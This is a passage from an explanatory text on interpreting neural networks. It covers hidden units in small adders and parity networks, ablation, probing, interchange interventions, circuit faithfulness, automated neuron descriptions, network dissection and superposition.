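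However, their table of hidden activations shows a simple pattern for this third unit. It is on for all ten problems whose sum is 0 to 3 and off for all six whose sum is 4 to 6, which makes it the high carry with on and off swapped. Three people who knew the task and had all 16 cases did not name it in print, so a unit without a name may still have a clear role.

The low carry has disappeared, since no unit separates the four problems with two right-hand 1s from the rest. Rumelhart and colleagues admit that it is "somewhat difficult to see" how the remaining connections always produce the right answer. For the middle digit, one rule that would work is to take the whole sum and add 4 if the "below four" unit is on:

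| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, plus 4 if it is below four | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Middle digit (1 if the total is above 5.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output unit can compute the whole sum from its direct connections by giving the left-hand digits twice as much weight. This rule tests whether the sum's remainder after division by four is at least two, without using the "less than two" unit. The table of activations shows what all three units detect, but not whether the trained network uses this rule or another that involves all three.

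Right after this example, Rumelhart and colleagues caution readers about interpreting hidden units, "especially when the number of hidden units exceeds the minimum number required". Their reason is that back-propagation usually produces distributed rather than local representations.

Spare units can also lead researchers to a simpler algorithm, because a unit that training leaves unused shows that a smaller network would do. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of the parity and symmetry solutions before their networks found them. They say they often discovered neat solutions by providing more hidden units than necessary and noticing that some went unused.

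It also matters whether the task divides into independent parts. Another of their networks copied three binary digits to its outputs, or flipped each one if a fourth input, the negation bit, was on. With the bit on, 011 becomes 100. Training reduced this to three separate exclusive-or problems, each with its own hidden unit, and set all the unneeded weights to zero. Two of the hidden units detected that the negation bit and their digit were both off, and the third detected that both were on. Each unit can be read alone because the output digits don't affect one another. In binary addition, by contrast, the middle digit of the sum depends on all four inputs.

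### Adding without carrying

*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a larger network that adds two eight-digit binary numbers and discards any overflow, which makes the task a form of modular addition. The programmer who trained it expected it to use carries, like the adding circuit in a computer, but found that it worked differently. The programmer had thought it might need at least eight layers, because a carry sometimes has to pass through every column, as in 11111111 + 00000001. But training produced perfect solutions with only two hidden layers, of 12 and 10 units, and an output layer of 8.

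In the first hidden layer, the weights roughly doubled from each digit to the next, and corresponding digits of the two binary numbers usually had the same weight. A single unit could therefore receive the sum of both numbers, or of part of each. As a sum increases, each of its binary digits switches on and off at regular intervals. The digit worth 4, for example, is off for sums from 0 to 3, on from 4 to 7, and off from 8 to 11. The first-layer units used an unusual activation function, shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave, so their activations could rise and fall as the sum increased. Different units did so at different rates, and the later layers combined and sharpened these signals to produce the digits of the sum.

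This procedure passes no carry from column to column. It depends heavily on the activation function, which the programmer designed for logical tasks. A logistic unit's output always rises with its total input, so in the 1986 network the middle output unit needs another unit's help to turn off at a sum of four and on again at six.

The programmer couldn't make sense of the weights at first. They became readable after the programmer removed layers and units and repeatedly rounded weights already close to simple values, such as 1, 0.5 or −0.25, letting training continue after each rounding. Some of the tidiness in the final network therefore came from the rounding.

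### Why these procedures were legible

All of these networks have few units, and each performs a task whose rule we already know. We can use the rule to work out which intermediate results to look for, though it can also lead us to expect carries where there are none. If we didn't know that the inputs were numbers, we would be very unlikely to guess "the sum is below four".

Each input is also either on or off, so a hidden unit receives only a limited number of different totals, and large weights can push all of them towards the ends of the logistic curve. Rumelhart and colleagues found that hidden units tended towards these extremes unless the task called for intermediate values. When a unit stays near the extremes, a short table of "on" and "off" can describe it almost completely. If it took many intermediate values, we would also have to explain how each one affected the units that received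 it.

Finally, the researchers could run every possible input. Parity with four inputs has 16 patterns, symmetry with six has 64, and two-digit binary addition has 16. We can therefore check a proposed description, such as "on when the sum is below four", against every case and find any exceptions.

But the networks were trained on every possible input, so they were never tested on a new one. In *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, Thornton (1996) left out one of the 16 parity patterns, chosen at random, and trained networks with between 3 and 80 hidden units on the other 15. Even when the networks learned those 15 almost perfectly, they did considerably worse than chance on the missing pattern.

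A network whose hidden activations depended only on how many inputs were on would have done much better. A missing pattern with one, two or three active inputs would produce the same activations as other patterns that the network had already learned, so the network would answer correctly for 14 of the 16 possible omissions, all except 0000 and 1111. Most of Thornton's networks must have learned something else. Thornton attributes their errors to the four patterns most similar to the missing one, which differ from it in a single input and all have the opposite answer. Without the missing pattern in the training set, these four lead the network to give their answer for it too.

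Correct outputs on the training patterns are weak evidence of a procedure. The evidence that the 1986 network counts comes from a table of its hidden activations for every possible input. Nobody could draw up such a table for NETtalk, because its window of seven characters, with 29 possibilities for each, allows about 17 billion inputs.

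## How is a claim about what a hidden unit does tested?

In a network too large to check on every input, a description of a hidden unit is a hypothesis. Researchers test it with five main kinds of evidence. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and applies each to the low carry, the unit in the hand-drawn two-digit adder that comes on when both right-hand digits are 1.

| Evidence | What the researcher does | Result for the low carry | What it leaves open |
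|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Reads the connections into and out of the unit | It adds up the right-hand digits | In a large network, whether later units cancel its effect |
| Exciting inputs | Finds the inputs that activate the unit most | All four sums with two right-hand 1s activate it | Whether other data would too, and what the activation is for |
| Decoding | Trains a simple classifier to predict a property from activations | The unit's activation reveals the carry | Whether the network uses it |
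| Ablation | Fixes the unit at zero or at its average | Those four sums go wrong | Which intermediate result the network lost |
| Interchange | Gives the unit the value it has on another input | The two left-hand digits change as a carried 1 would change them | Whether another algorithm fits equally well |

This order applies to networks that nobody can trace in full. In the symmetry network, a person can prove what the hidden units do from the weights alone, by following every weight through to the output.

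### Edge detectors that measured curvature

After Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that prefer bars and edges, most researchers assumed that the cells detect the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, gave two reasons to doubt this. Boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The cells also respond, less vigorously, to texture and to gradual changes of light, and these weaker responses might carry useful information.

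Gradual changes of light could reveal how a surface curves. Curvature is hard to work out from shading, though, because shading also depends on the direction of the light and the tilt of the surface. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to report the curvature of simple geometrical surfaces from shaded images. Its hidden units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of real cells that physiologists took for bar or edge detectors. An experimenter who probed the units with bars and edges would have called them bar or edge detectors too, although the network used them to compute curvature. That role becomes clear only from a unit's connections to the next stage, which Lehky and Sejnowski named its "projective field".

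Both descriptions can fit the same unit. For example, a hypothetical unit applies weights of −1, 2 and −1 to three neighbouring pixels, whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

| Pattern | Brightness of the three pixels | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| Bright bar | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Edge | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Steady ramp | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0 |
| Gentle bulge | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.2 |

No pattern activates this unit more than the bright bar, but the bar might never occur in the task the unit performs. The unit's total measures how sharply the brightness bends, and a later unit could use small totals, such as 0.2, to estimate the curvature of a surface.

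The network shows that a receptive field shaped like an edge is compatible with computing curvature, so the receptive field alone is not enough to determine what a cell does. This doesn't prove that cells in the cortex compute curvature.

### A unit that changes its meaning with the data

A list of the inputs that activate a unit most can mislead even about what the unit detects. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. They fed it sentences from several data sets and looked at the ten that activated a given unit most.

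The questions from the website Quora that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each list suggests a clear but different name for the unit.

Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for single units and in only 14 percent of the random sets. Across four data sets, however, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 units. A recognisable pattern therefore doesn't show that a unit is a better thing to describe than an arbitrary mixture.

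Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, and each data set occupies its own region of the space of activations. The sentences furthest along any direction in one data set therefore tend to resemble one another, but they need not resemble the sentences furthest along the same direction in another data set. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets. The comparison with random directions seems just as necessary, because without it a success rate of 80 percent looks impressive.

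### Information that is present but unused

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish four claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that a component's activations contain certain information. The second is that the network uses that information. The third is that the component has a particular causal role, meaning the operation it performs. The fourth is that several components are organised so that their roles depend on one another.

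Decoding supports only the claim that information is present. The usual decoder, or probe, computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations plus a constant, and researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), studies between 2016 and 2019 used probes to find many kinds of information in language networks, such as syntactic categories and sentence length.

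A probe can also compute the property itself. If we give a probe the four input digits of the adder, it can add the two right-hand digits, subtract 1.5, and report a carry whenever the result is positive. It will be right every time, although the network has not yet computed anything. Perfect accuracy at some layer therefore doesn't show that the network has computed the property by that layer.

A probe's success also does not show that later layers need the property it decodes. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy did not reflect how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. Similarly, neuroscientists can decode the category of an object a person sees from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

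### Removing a unit

One way to test whether a network uses a unit is to remove it. Mozer and Smolensky proposed this in *Skeletonization* (1989) as a way to trim networks and understand what remains. They explain that large outgoing weights don't reliably show that a unit matters. The effects of several large weights may cancel. The receiving units may already be near the flat part of their activation curve, where more input changes little, or their own outgoing weights may be small. The unit's activation may also hardly vary, in which case it does no more than a bias would.

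They define a unit's relevance as the increase in error when it is gone:

*ρ*ᵢ = *E*(without unit *i*) − *E*(with unit *i*)

Directly measuring how much the error rises when a unit is removed takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky instead imagine a gate *α*ᵢ that multiplies the unit's activation and equals 1 when the unit runs normally and 0 when it is removed. They estimate the rise in error from the slope at *α*ᵢ = 1, as *ρ*ᵢ ≈ −∂*E*/∂*α*ᵢ, and compute the slopes for all units together with a procedure much like back-propagation. The estimate assumes that the error changes at a constant rate as *α*ᵢ goes from 1 to 0.

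In one test, a network had four inputs. The first was enough to determine the answer, and the second was only correlated with the answer. The second input's weight grew to more than a third of the first's because weights reflect correlations in the training data, but its relevance was close to zero.

In another task, the output had to come on when inputs A and B were both on or, as an exception, when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and another the exception. Without the exception unit, the network would still get 15 of 16 patterns right, and its estimated importance was accordingly low, at 0.17 against 1.49 for the rule unit. But a unit's estimated importance depends on how the researcher measures error. These figures use the plain difference between output and target. With the squared error used in training, the exception unit came out slightly ahead, 0.033 to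 0.029. The slope of the squared error shrinks as outputs approach their targets, and the network learns the exception last, so the exception pattern dominated the estimate.

The effect of removing a unit also depends on which other units are present. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised to find that networks often still met the required accuracy after losing a hidden unit, even without further training. If two units do the same job, each has a relevance of zero, although the network would fail if both were removed.

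Ablation can also mislead in large networks, because later components may partly make up for the missing one. Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. The amount of compensation varied from input to input. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and later components add 2 more than usual once the head is gone. The score drops by only 1, so the head looks far less important than it is.

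Ablation can also make a component seem more important than it is. When experimenters suddenly silenced a song region in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once, but singing recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the breakdown did not show what the region itself does.

### Counting what each unit contributes

Dennis Sanger proposed a different tool in 1989, which Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe and extend. Sanger's contribution analysis multiplies a unit's activation by its weight to an output, and then by the sign of the target. For input pattern *i*, sending unit *j* and output *k*, with targets of 0 or 1:

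*c*ᵢⱼₖ = *w*ⱼₖ *a*ᵢⱼ (2*t*ₖᵢ − 1)

A positive contribution pushes the output towards its target, and a negative one pushes it away. In the trained exclusive-or network, the connection from the hidden unit to the output has a weight of −4. When both inputs are off, the unit is on and the target is 0, so it contributes (−4) × 1 × (−1) = +4. Each input's direct connection to the output has a weight of −2. When both inputs are on, each contributes +2, but when only one is on, it contributes −2, and the output is correct only because its bias is larger. Neither the weight nor the activation alone shows that the same connection helps with one pattern and hinders with another.

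For a unit that feeds only the output, the size of its contribution equals how much the output's total would change if the unit were set to zero. The method doesn't give this figure for units that affect the output through other units.

Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk and looked for the main dimensions along which contributions varied. Shultz and Elman used it on networks whose inputs also connect directly to the outputs, so studying the hidden units alone would miss much of the computation. Some of their networks compared the sum of two digits with a third number. The hidden unit mainly separated "equal" from "unequal". No unit was dedicated to addition, because every unit already adds up its inputs.

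### Swapping one value for another

An ablation shows that something goes wrong without the unit, while an interchange intervention tests a specific prediction about the network's output. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the unit's activation, then runs the network on a base input, replacing the unit's activation with the recorded one. Everything after the unit is computed as usual. Making the same swap in the hypothesized algorithm gives the predicted output.

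In the adder, let the source be 01 + 01, which turns the low carry on, and let the base be 10 + 00, which leaves it off. After the swap, the high carry receives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and comes on. The answer changes from 010 to 100, or from 2 to 4 in decimal. On paper, carrying a 1 into the left-hand column also adds 2, so the prediction holds. Other pairs are less obliging:

| Base | Source | Low carry after the swap | Answer by the paper method | Network's answer |
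|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 00 | 01 + 01 | on | 100 | 100 |
| 01 + 10 | 01 + 01 | on | 101 | 100 |
| 01 + 11 | 00 + 00 | off | 010 | 011 |

The two left-hand digits always match, but the right-hand digit doesn't always. On paper, we write down the right-hand digit without using the carry, but in the network the low carry sends −2 to the right output, so changing the carry can change that digit too. This difference never shows up in ordinary sums, because there the carry always matches the digits that produced it.

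The network matches the paper method in 176 of the 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 69 percent. This figure overstates the support for the hypothesis, because in 160 pairs the base and source have the same carry and the swap changes nothing. In the other 96 pairs, only 16 answers match. A revised algorithm, which makes the answer's right-hand digit 1 only if the sum of the right-hand digits minus twice the carry is at least 1, matches the network in all 256 pairs. So the unit holds the carry, but the network doesn't follow the paper method.

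Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, define the intervention in general terms. Let *M*(*s*) be the state of the whole network on a source input *s*, and let *z* be the value of unit *a* in that state. The intervention *M*ₐ←𝓏(*b*) runs the network on a base input *b* with *a* held at *z*. In their example, a language model completes "The year after 2023 is" while a unit is held at the value it takes for the year 2000. If that unit alone carries the year, the model should answer 2001.

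The swap can put the network in a state that no real input produces, such as a carry from 0 + 1. The test has to separate the carry from the digits in this way because, as long as they always agree, nobody can tell which of them the correct output depends on. Causal abstraction extends such tests from one unit to a whole algorithm.

### Testing a whole circuit

When several units together produce a behaviour, researchers test them as a circuit. They fix every unit outside the circuit at its average activation over a data set and check whether the network still produces the behaviour. Then they do the reverse, fixing the units in the circuit and letting the rest of the network run. Fixing units at zero is simpler, but later units may almost never receive that value.

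Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two measures based on these tests. Let *m* be a measure of the behaviour. After "The parents", for example, it could be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". With E for the average over inputs:

Faithfulness(*C*) = (E[*m*(*C*)] − E[*m*(∅)]) / (E[*m*(*M*)] − E[*m*(∅)])

Completeness(*C*) = (E[*m*(*C̄*)] − E[*m*(∅)]) / (E[*m*(*M*)] − E[*m*(∅)])

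Here *M* is the intact model, *C* is the model with only the circuit running, *C̄* is the model with everything except the circuit running, and ∅ is the model with all units fixed. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

Suppose the intact model prefers "are" by 5 points on average, and by 1 point with every unit fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 points, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, so it reproduces most of the behaviour. If the network without the circuit gives 1.8 points, completeness is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.2, so the rest of the network still produces a fifth of the behaviour.

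The second measure, completeness, detects duplicates. If either of two groups of units can produce the whole behaviour, a circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible result for a faithful circuit, because the other group still produces the behaviour when the circuit is removed.

Averaging can still hide failures. If the intact model scores 5 on each of two sentences and the circuit scores 9 on one and 1 on the other, faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though the circuit matches the model on neither.

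### Explanations written by language models

Hundreds of thousands of units are too many to examine by hand, so researchers have used language models instead. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of about 300,000 units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then predicted each unit's activations from the description alone. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

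Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the units that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent. The units came on for 64 percent of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the texts that activated them fitted the descriptions. A unit described as responding to days of the week came on for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday".

A description with such errors can still score high because the score came from only ten excerpts, five that activated the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" but its description says "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5 percent.

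The descriptions were even worse at predicting the effects of interventions. Huang and colleagues gave the model tasks it could already do, such as converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. They then swapped the activations of the units whose descriptions best matched the concept involved. On most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as swapping the same number of randomly chosen units. Descriptions that mentioned numbers did somewhat better. Swapping units chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words changed the answers far more often, so the layers did contain units with causal effects, but choosing by description missed them. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single unit changed the model's behaviour. They tried only two tasks per concept, and a unit with no effect on those may matter in others.

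By 2026, researchers were automatically writing and scoring descriptions on a large scale, mostly for features found by sparse autoencoders, and using the scores to compare methods. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined how four public scoring systems build their test items. In one common test, called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and an excerpt with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. The software marks the words that activated the feature in real examples, and words from text where the feature is inactive in false ones.

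The software marked an average of 3.6 words in the false examples and 1.9 in the real ones. A rule that used only the number of marks, without the description, was right 96.9 percent of the time, with real and false examples weighted equally. The language models that were given the description were right 83.8 percent of the time. The counting rule required information about how many marks the false examples carried. A version without that information was still more accurate than the language models on 500 new features, 90.2 to 84.4 percent, though the result was inconclusive on a small sample from a different model.

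The descriptions still carry some information about the features, however. When Chen cut text at random points, which removes the clues from position, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activations. When the descriptions were shuffled among features, the correlation fell to 0.01. Chen also did not find that the flaw had put published rankings in the wrong order. The result undermines the absolute score, which Chen recommends reporting beside the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

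Other work raises doubts that better test items would not remove. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises methods that describe a unit from its strongest activations, because some units may have no well-defined function to describe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concerns a method that turns an activation into a sentence and then tries to reconstruct the activation from that sentence. A successful reconstruction shows that the sentence contains enough information to identify the activation, but testing whether it correctly states what the activation does in the model requires an intervention.

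### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks by the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
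|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the one mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| For one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The same change works on other prompts |

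The evidence in the first row supports no stronger claim because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. Under this scheme, a description that predicts when a feature activates is evidence of association, even when its author presents it as the feature's meaning. A circuit ablation reaches the second rung, but its result covers only one kind of ablation on the prompts tested, and a different circuit might pass the same test.

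More data of the same kind may not help. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but never by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, if topic and sentiment always change together in a researcher's data, no analysis of those data can show which of the two a unit represents.

Even when each unit's role is clear, researchers need further experiments to learn how the units are organised. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, where activity in both halves of a motor area predicts the next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay that precedes the movement. Each half can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which recordings alone would not have shown.

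The adder has a version of the same problem. In the hand-drawn network, the high carry depends on the low carry, while in the alternative set of weights it depends directly on all four digits and not on the low carry. Both networks add every pair of numbers correctly, and ablating the low carry makes the same four sums wrong in each. But if we turn the low carry on during 10 + 00, the first network outputs 100, because the high carry comes on as well, while the second still outputs 010.

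## Does one unit in a large network stand for one feature?

The adder's low carry is held in a single unit, so changing one number is enough to test a claim about it. In a large network, a feature may not be confined to one unit. Much of the case for reading large networks one unit at a time comes from two units discovered in the 2010s, one that detected faces and one that tracked whether a review was favourable. Both appeared in networks trained without labels.

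### A face unit and a sentiment unit

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained an autoencoder on 10 million still frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network repeated the same stage three times. In each stage, filter units took input from small patches of the layer below, and pooling units combined neighbouring filters so that small shifts in a pattern did not change the response. A last step evened out local contrast. Training minimised the reconstruction error plus a sparseness penalty on the pooling units, much like Olshausen and Field's. The network had a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

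The researchers then looked for a face detector among the trained units. They tested every unit on 37,000 images, including 13,026 faces, trying 20 thresholds and keeping each unit's best result.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering "no face" every time | 64.8% |
| Best unit in a network with one layer | 71% |
| Best unit after training without images of faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple linear filters | 74% |
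| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

When the training images contained no faces, the best unit did no better than a simple filter, so the face unit's advantage came from the faces in its training data. The face unit also kept detecting faces when their size, position or viewing angle changed, and other units responded to cat faces and human bodies. But the face unit misclassified more than one in six images, and all these figures describe what activates the unit, not how the rest of the network uses its output.

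Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to its final activations, using film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and noticed that one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified reviews from the film website IMDB with 92.30 percent accuracy, against 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units. They concluded that almost everything the network retained about sentiment was in this one unit.

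They also showed that the unit affects what the network writes. When they held its value at 1, the network wrote favourable reviews. When they held it at −1, the network wrote complaints, though with some favourable sentences among them.

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked whether the information was really confined to that unit. They trained classifiers with and without it on four sets of reviews:

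| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit only | All units except the sentiment unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, full length | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, short | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, single sentences | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Amazon customers | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |

Removing the sentiment unit hardly changed the classifier's accuracy, and on the Stanford sentences accuracy rose slightly. On those sentences, most classifiers built from 100 randomly chosen units beat the sentiment unit alone, so the other units carry plenty of information about sentiment. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, not from the running network, and retrained the classifier each time, so we can't infer from their result how well the network would predict text without the unit.

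They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier using all the final activations to 52 percent, close to guessing. The activations at the end of a text depend heavily on its last words. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is a narrower feature than the opinion of a whole review.

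When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network from scratch, a similar unit appeared with its sign reversed. In later language models, however, sentiment seems to be better described by a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of units, than by a single unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the feature across a range of models, and that intervening along it changes the models' behaviour.

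### What happens when the axes turn

Two striking units could be lucky finds among thousands, or they could be nothing special because almost any mixture of units would look as meaningful. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the second in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They compared the images that most strongly activated single units with the images furthest along random directions, which are mixtures of units, in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier. Within each set, the images resembled one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found the same in BERT.

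Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the inspection of top images with a measurement. They assembled images in which people had marked the location of about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wheels, wood and stripes. For each unit, they highlighted the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent, and compared them with the places marked for each concept:

IoU = (area both highlighted and marked) / (area highlighted or marked)

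The sums run over the whole data set. A unit counts as a detector for its best concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeds 0.04. This standard is generous, because two areas of the same size need to overlap by only about 8 percent of each to meet it (0.08 / (2 − 0.08) ≈ 0.04). Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Human raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels at AlexNet's deepest convolutional layer, compared with 91 percent of labels that people had written.

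The main experiment randomly rotated the axes defined by the 256 units of that layer, in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. Later layers can undo the rotation and give exactly the same answers as before, so no information is lost. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations reduced it less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeats the test on networks trained on two other image collections, and the number again fell substantially in both.

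These results conflict with Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion less than they seem to. The few images that score highest along any direction may share an obvious property, even if the direction as a whole matches no concept. Network dissection measures how well activations match a concept across the whole data set, and by that measure individual units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do.

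The likely reason is the nonlinearity. AlexNet uses the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If two units receive totals of 2 and −2, the ReLU turns them into 2 and 0. Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same totals are 0 and 2.83. Applying the ReLU to these changes nothing because neither is negative, and rotating back gives 2 and −2 again. So the network would compute something different if its nonlinearity acted along other axes.

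The units therefore form a privileged basis, a set of axes singled out by the architecture. A feature that needs its own threshold is easiest to handle here if it has its own unit, whereas in a linear autoencoder any mixture of hidden units is as good as any other.

Even when it is useful for individual units to align with features, they may not, and the training conditions matter a good deal. Bau and colleagues found that networks trained without labels had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as an input. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each layer's activations during training, sharply reduced the number of readable units while accuracy went from 50.0 to 50.5 percent, so a network evidently doesn't need units that people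 can name to perform well.

### Readable units and important units

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1986 that a concept may be a pattern of activity across many units rather than a single unit. On this view, the network's exact rules apply to units but meaning belongs to the patterns, so a unit can be essential to the calculation without having a meaning by itself.

The opposite is possible too: a unit may have an obvious name and contribute little. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a measure of how strongly a unit prefers one class of image:

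selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

Here *μ*₁ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and *μ*₂ is its average for all the others. The researchers then fixed units at zero and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and this drop was only 0.095. In a network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. The researchers also compared networks trained on real labels with networks that had memorised shuffled ones. The memorising networks lost accuracy faster as the researchers removed units, which suggests that reliance on single units is a sign of poor generalisation.

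But class selectivity can miss a good feature detector. A unit that detected fur perfectly, with an average activation of 1 for cats, deer, dogs and horses and 0 for the other six CIFAR-10 classes, would have a selectivity of (1 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5, while a unit that responded only to cats would score 1. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features.

How damage is measured also matters, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in a direct reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. When they removed from the place-recognition AlexNet a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. With 365 classes, those two losses together lower overall accuracy by only (15 + 23)/365, or about 0.1 points.

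More than half the units in the same layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. Some of these drops are probably due to chance, because each class had only 200 test images and the researchers took the largest of 365 changes. But the affected classes tended to match what the unit appeared to detect. Removing a waterfall unit lowered the waterfall class by 50 points and also harmed fountains and hot springs. Removing a more selective unit did more damage to its worst-affected class but less damage overall.

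I would not expect a bed detector to matter for recognising beaches, and an average over all places mostly measures whether it does.

 

Ablation shows only what a trained network relies on. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

### More features than units

Many units have no single obvious feature. One of Bau and colleagues' examples responded to horses and dogs, which might count as one broad feature. Another responded to white ellipsoids and jets, which are harder to see as one feature. Units like this are polysemantic, as was Elman and Zipser's unit that responded to both *g* and the vowel in "bee".

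Superposition, the storage of more features than there are units, is one explanation for why one unit can respond to several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. A layer may have room for all its features at right angles to one another, but along axes that don't match the units, as in the mixed linear autoencoder. A layer may also represent a feature as something other than a direction.

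*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examines superposition in networks small enough to draw. The network has to reproduce a list of features *x* after squeezing it through a smaller hidden layer:

*h* = *Wx*, and output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Suppose a network represents five features, each either on (1) or off (0), with two hidden units. Each feature has an arrow in a plane, and the hidden layer holds the sum of the arrows for the features that are on. Five arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, but they can point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read out a feature, the network multiplies the hidden activations by that feature's arrow, adds the bias and applies the ReLU.

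Suppose the squared length of each arrow is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447. A feature that is on then adds 1.447 to its own output, 0.447 to each of its two neighbours, and −1.171 to each of the two features further round. The bias exactly cancels the 0.447 added to each neighbour.

| Features on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
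| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
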